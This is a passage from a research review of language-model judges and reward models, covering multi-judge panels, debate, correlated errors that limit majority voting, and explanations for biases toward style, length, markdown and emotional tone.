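The second method passes several judges' opinions to another model, which picks one or writes its own verdict. On average this was slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by no more than 2%, but it was more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. When GPT-4o mini wrote the verdict after reading all four opinions, it kept 85% of its verdicts on CALM's preference pairs after a swap, compared with 79% when it judged alone. When an answer was padded, it kept 77%, compared with 79% alone.

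That difference makes sense if the judges have different biases on order but similar ones on other cues. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the second answer and GPT-4o slightly favoured the first, so such preferences can offset each other. Debate also improved when the critic was a model altered internally so that order could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o mini kept 83% of its verdicts on MT-Bench after three rounds, compared with 65% when it debated itself.

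Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose nine judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. If instead a cue misleads all nine on the same 10% of pairs and their other errors are independent, each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority cannot be right more than 90% of the time, however many similar judges are added.

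Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine judges from seven model families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On the main dataset the mean correlation between judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On the other two datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting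 the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even when the weights were set using the correct labels.

These are classification tasks, and some shared errors may be on items where the human majority is debatable. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap on the main dataset, and the panel was also worth about two votes on pairs from RewardBench. A developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel still protects against choosing a bad one. It offers little protection, though, against a cue like emotional tone, which Lukassen and colleagues found tends to change different judges' verdicts on the same prompts.

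### Where the biases come from

Missing knowledge accounts for much of the failure on questions with checkable answers. Reference answers removed the style effect in two decision models and helped full judges, and reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the solution. But missing knowledge isn't the full explanation, because GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. It also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose one of the two answers in Soumik's markdown test, since both had the same content.

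A second proposed cause is training on human preferences. People tend to vote for longer and more polished answers, so a model trained on their votes may learn to prefer them too. The training data clearly matter. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models that shared a Llama base, and one was twice as sensitive to cues as the other. Training against known cues also made other judges less sensitive to them.

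Human preference data are not necessary for the bias. Kev-4B's developer trained it on classification datasets, generated rules, consumer complaints and data about developer tools, with no human preferences, and it still lost 26 points when the wrong answers were elaborate. It may have inherited the bias from its base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which learned from ordinary text in which careful writing often comes with careful content. Running the base model on the same RM-Bench pairs would test this. Preference training also can't fully explain the effect of length, because Maia Polo and colleagues found that judges reward length less than people do, and the 2026 judges penalise padding.

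The third explanation is that polish is usually a valid sign of quality. A judge that uses it is then making a reasonable guess, which fails only in tests that put the polish on the wrong answer. If content and style are independent pieces of evidence, their log odds add:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{plain answer better})}{P(\text{elaborate answer better})} = \text{evidence from content} - \text{evidence from style}$$

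Suppose the more elaborate answer is the better one in 60% of everyday pairs. Style then adds $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, to the log odds that the elaborate answer is better. A judge that is 55% sure of the plain answer from the content alone has log odds of 0.20 in its favor, so it should switch to the elaborate one. A judge that is 93% sure should drop only to 90%. Style shifts the log odds by the same amount in both cases, but it changes the verdict only when the judge is unsure.

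This explains several results. References and reasoning help because they strengthen the evidence from content. Cues changed more verdicts on CALM's closer pairs. Kev-4B lost accuracy on elaborate right answers when a reference replaced its reliance on style. The preference for markdown is strongest in mathematics and coding, where layout does help a reader. The same explanation predicts that a warning about style will do little for a judge that can't evaluate the content, since the warning removes one source of evidence without supplying another.

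The explanation fits emotional tone badly. Rewriting the better answer in an angry or sad tone overturned most verdicts in Subramanian's tests. The ordinary judges got 85% to 89% of the unedited CALM pairs right, and a weak but useful cue should not outweigh such strong evidence. Either the rewrites damaged the answers more than their designers intended, or training has taught judges to treat a hostile or distressed tone as a fault in itself. Preference training could plausibly do that, because developers want assistants to stay calm. To test these possibilities, researchers could have people check the rewrites, and could train reward models from one base model on the same preference pairs, with and without the pairs that differ in tone.
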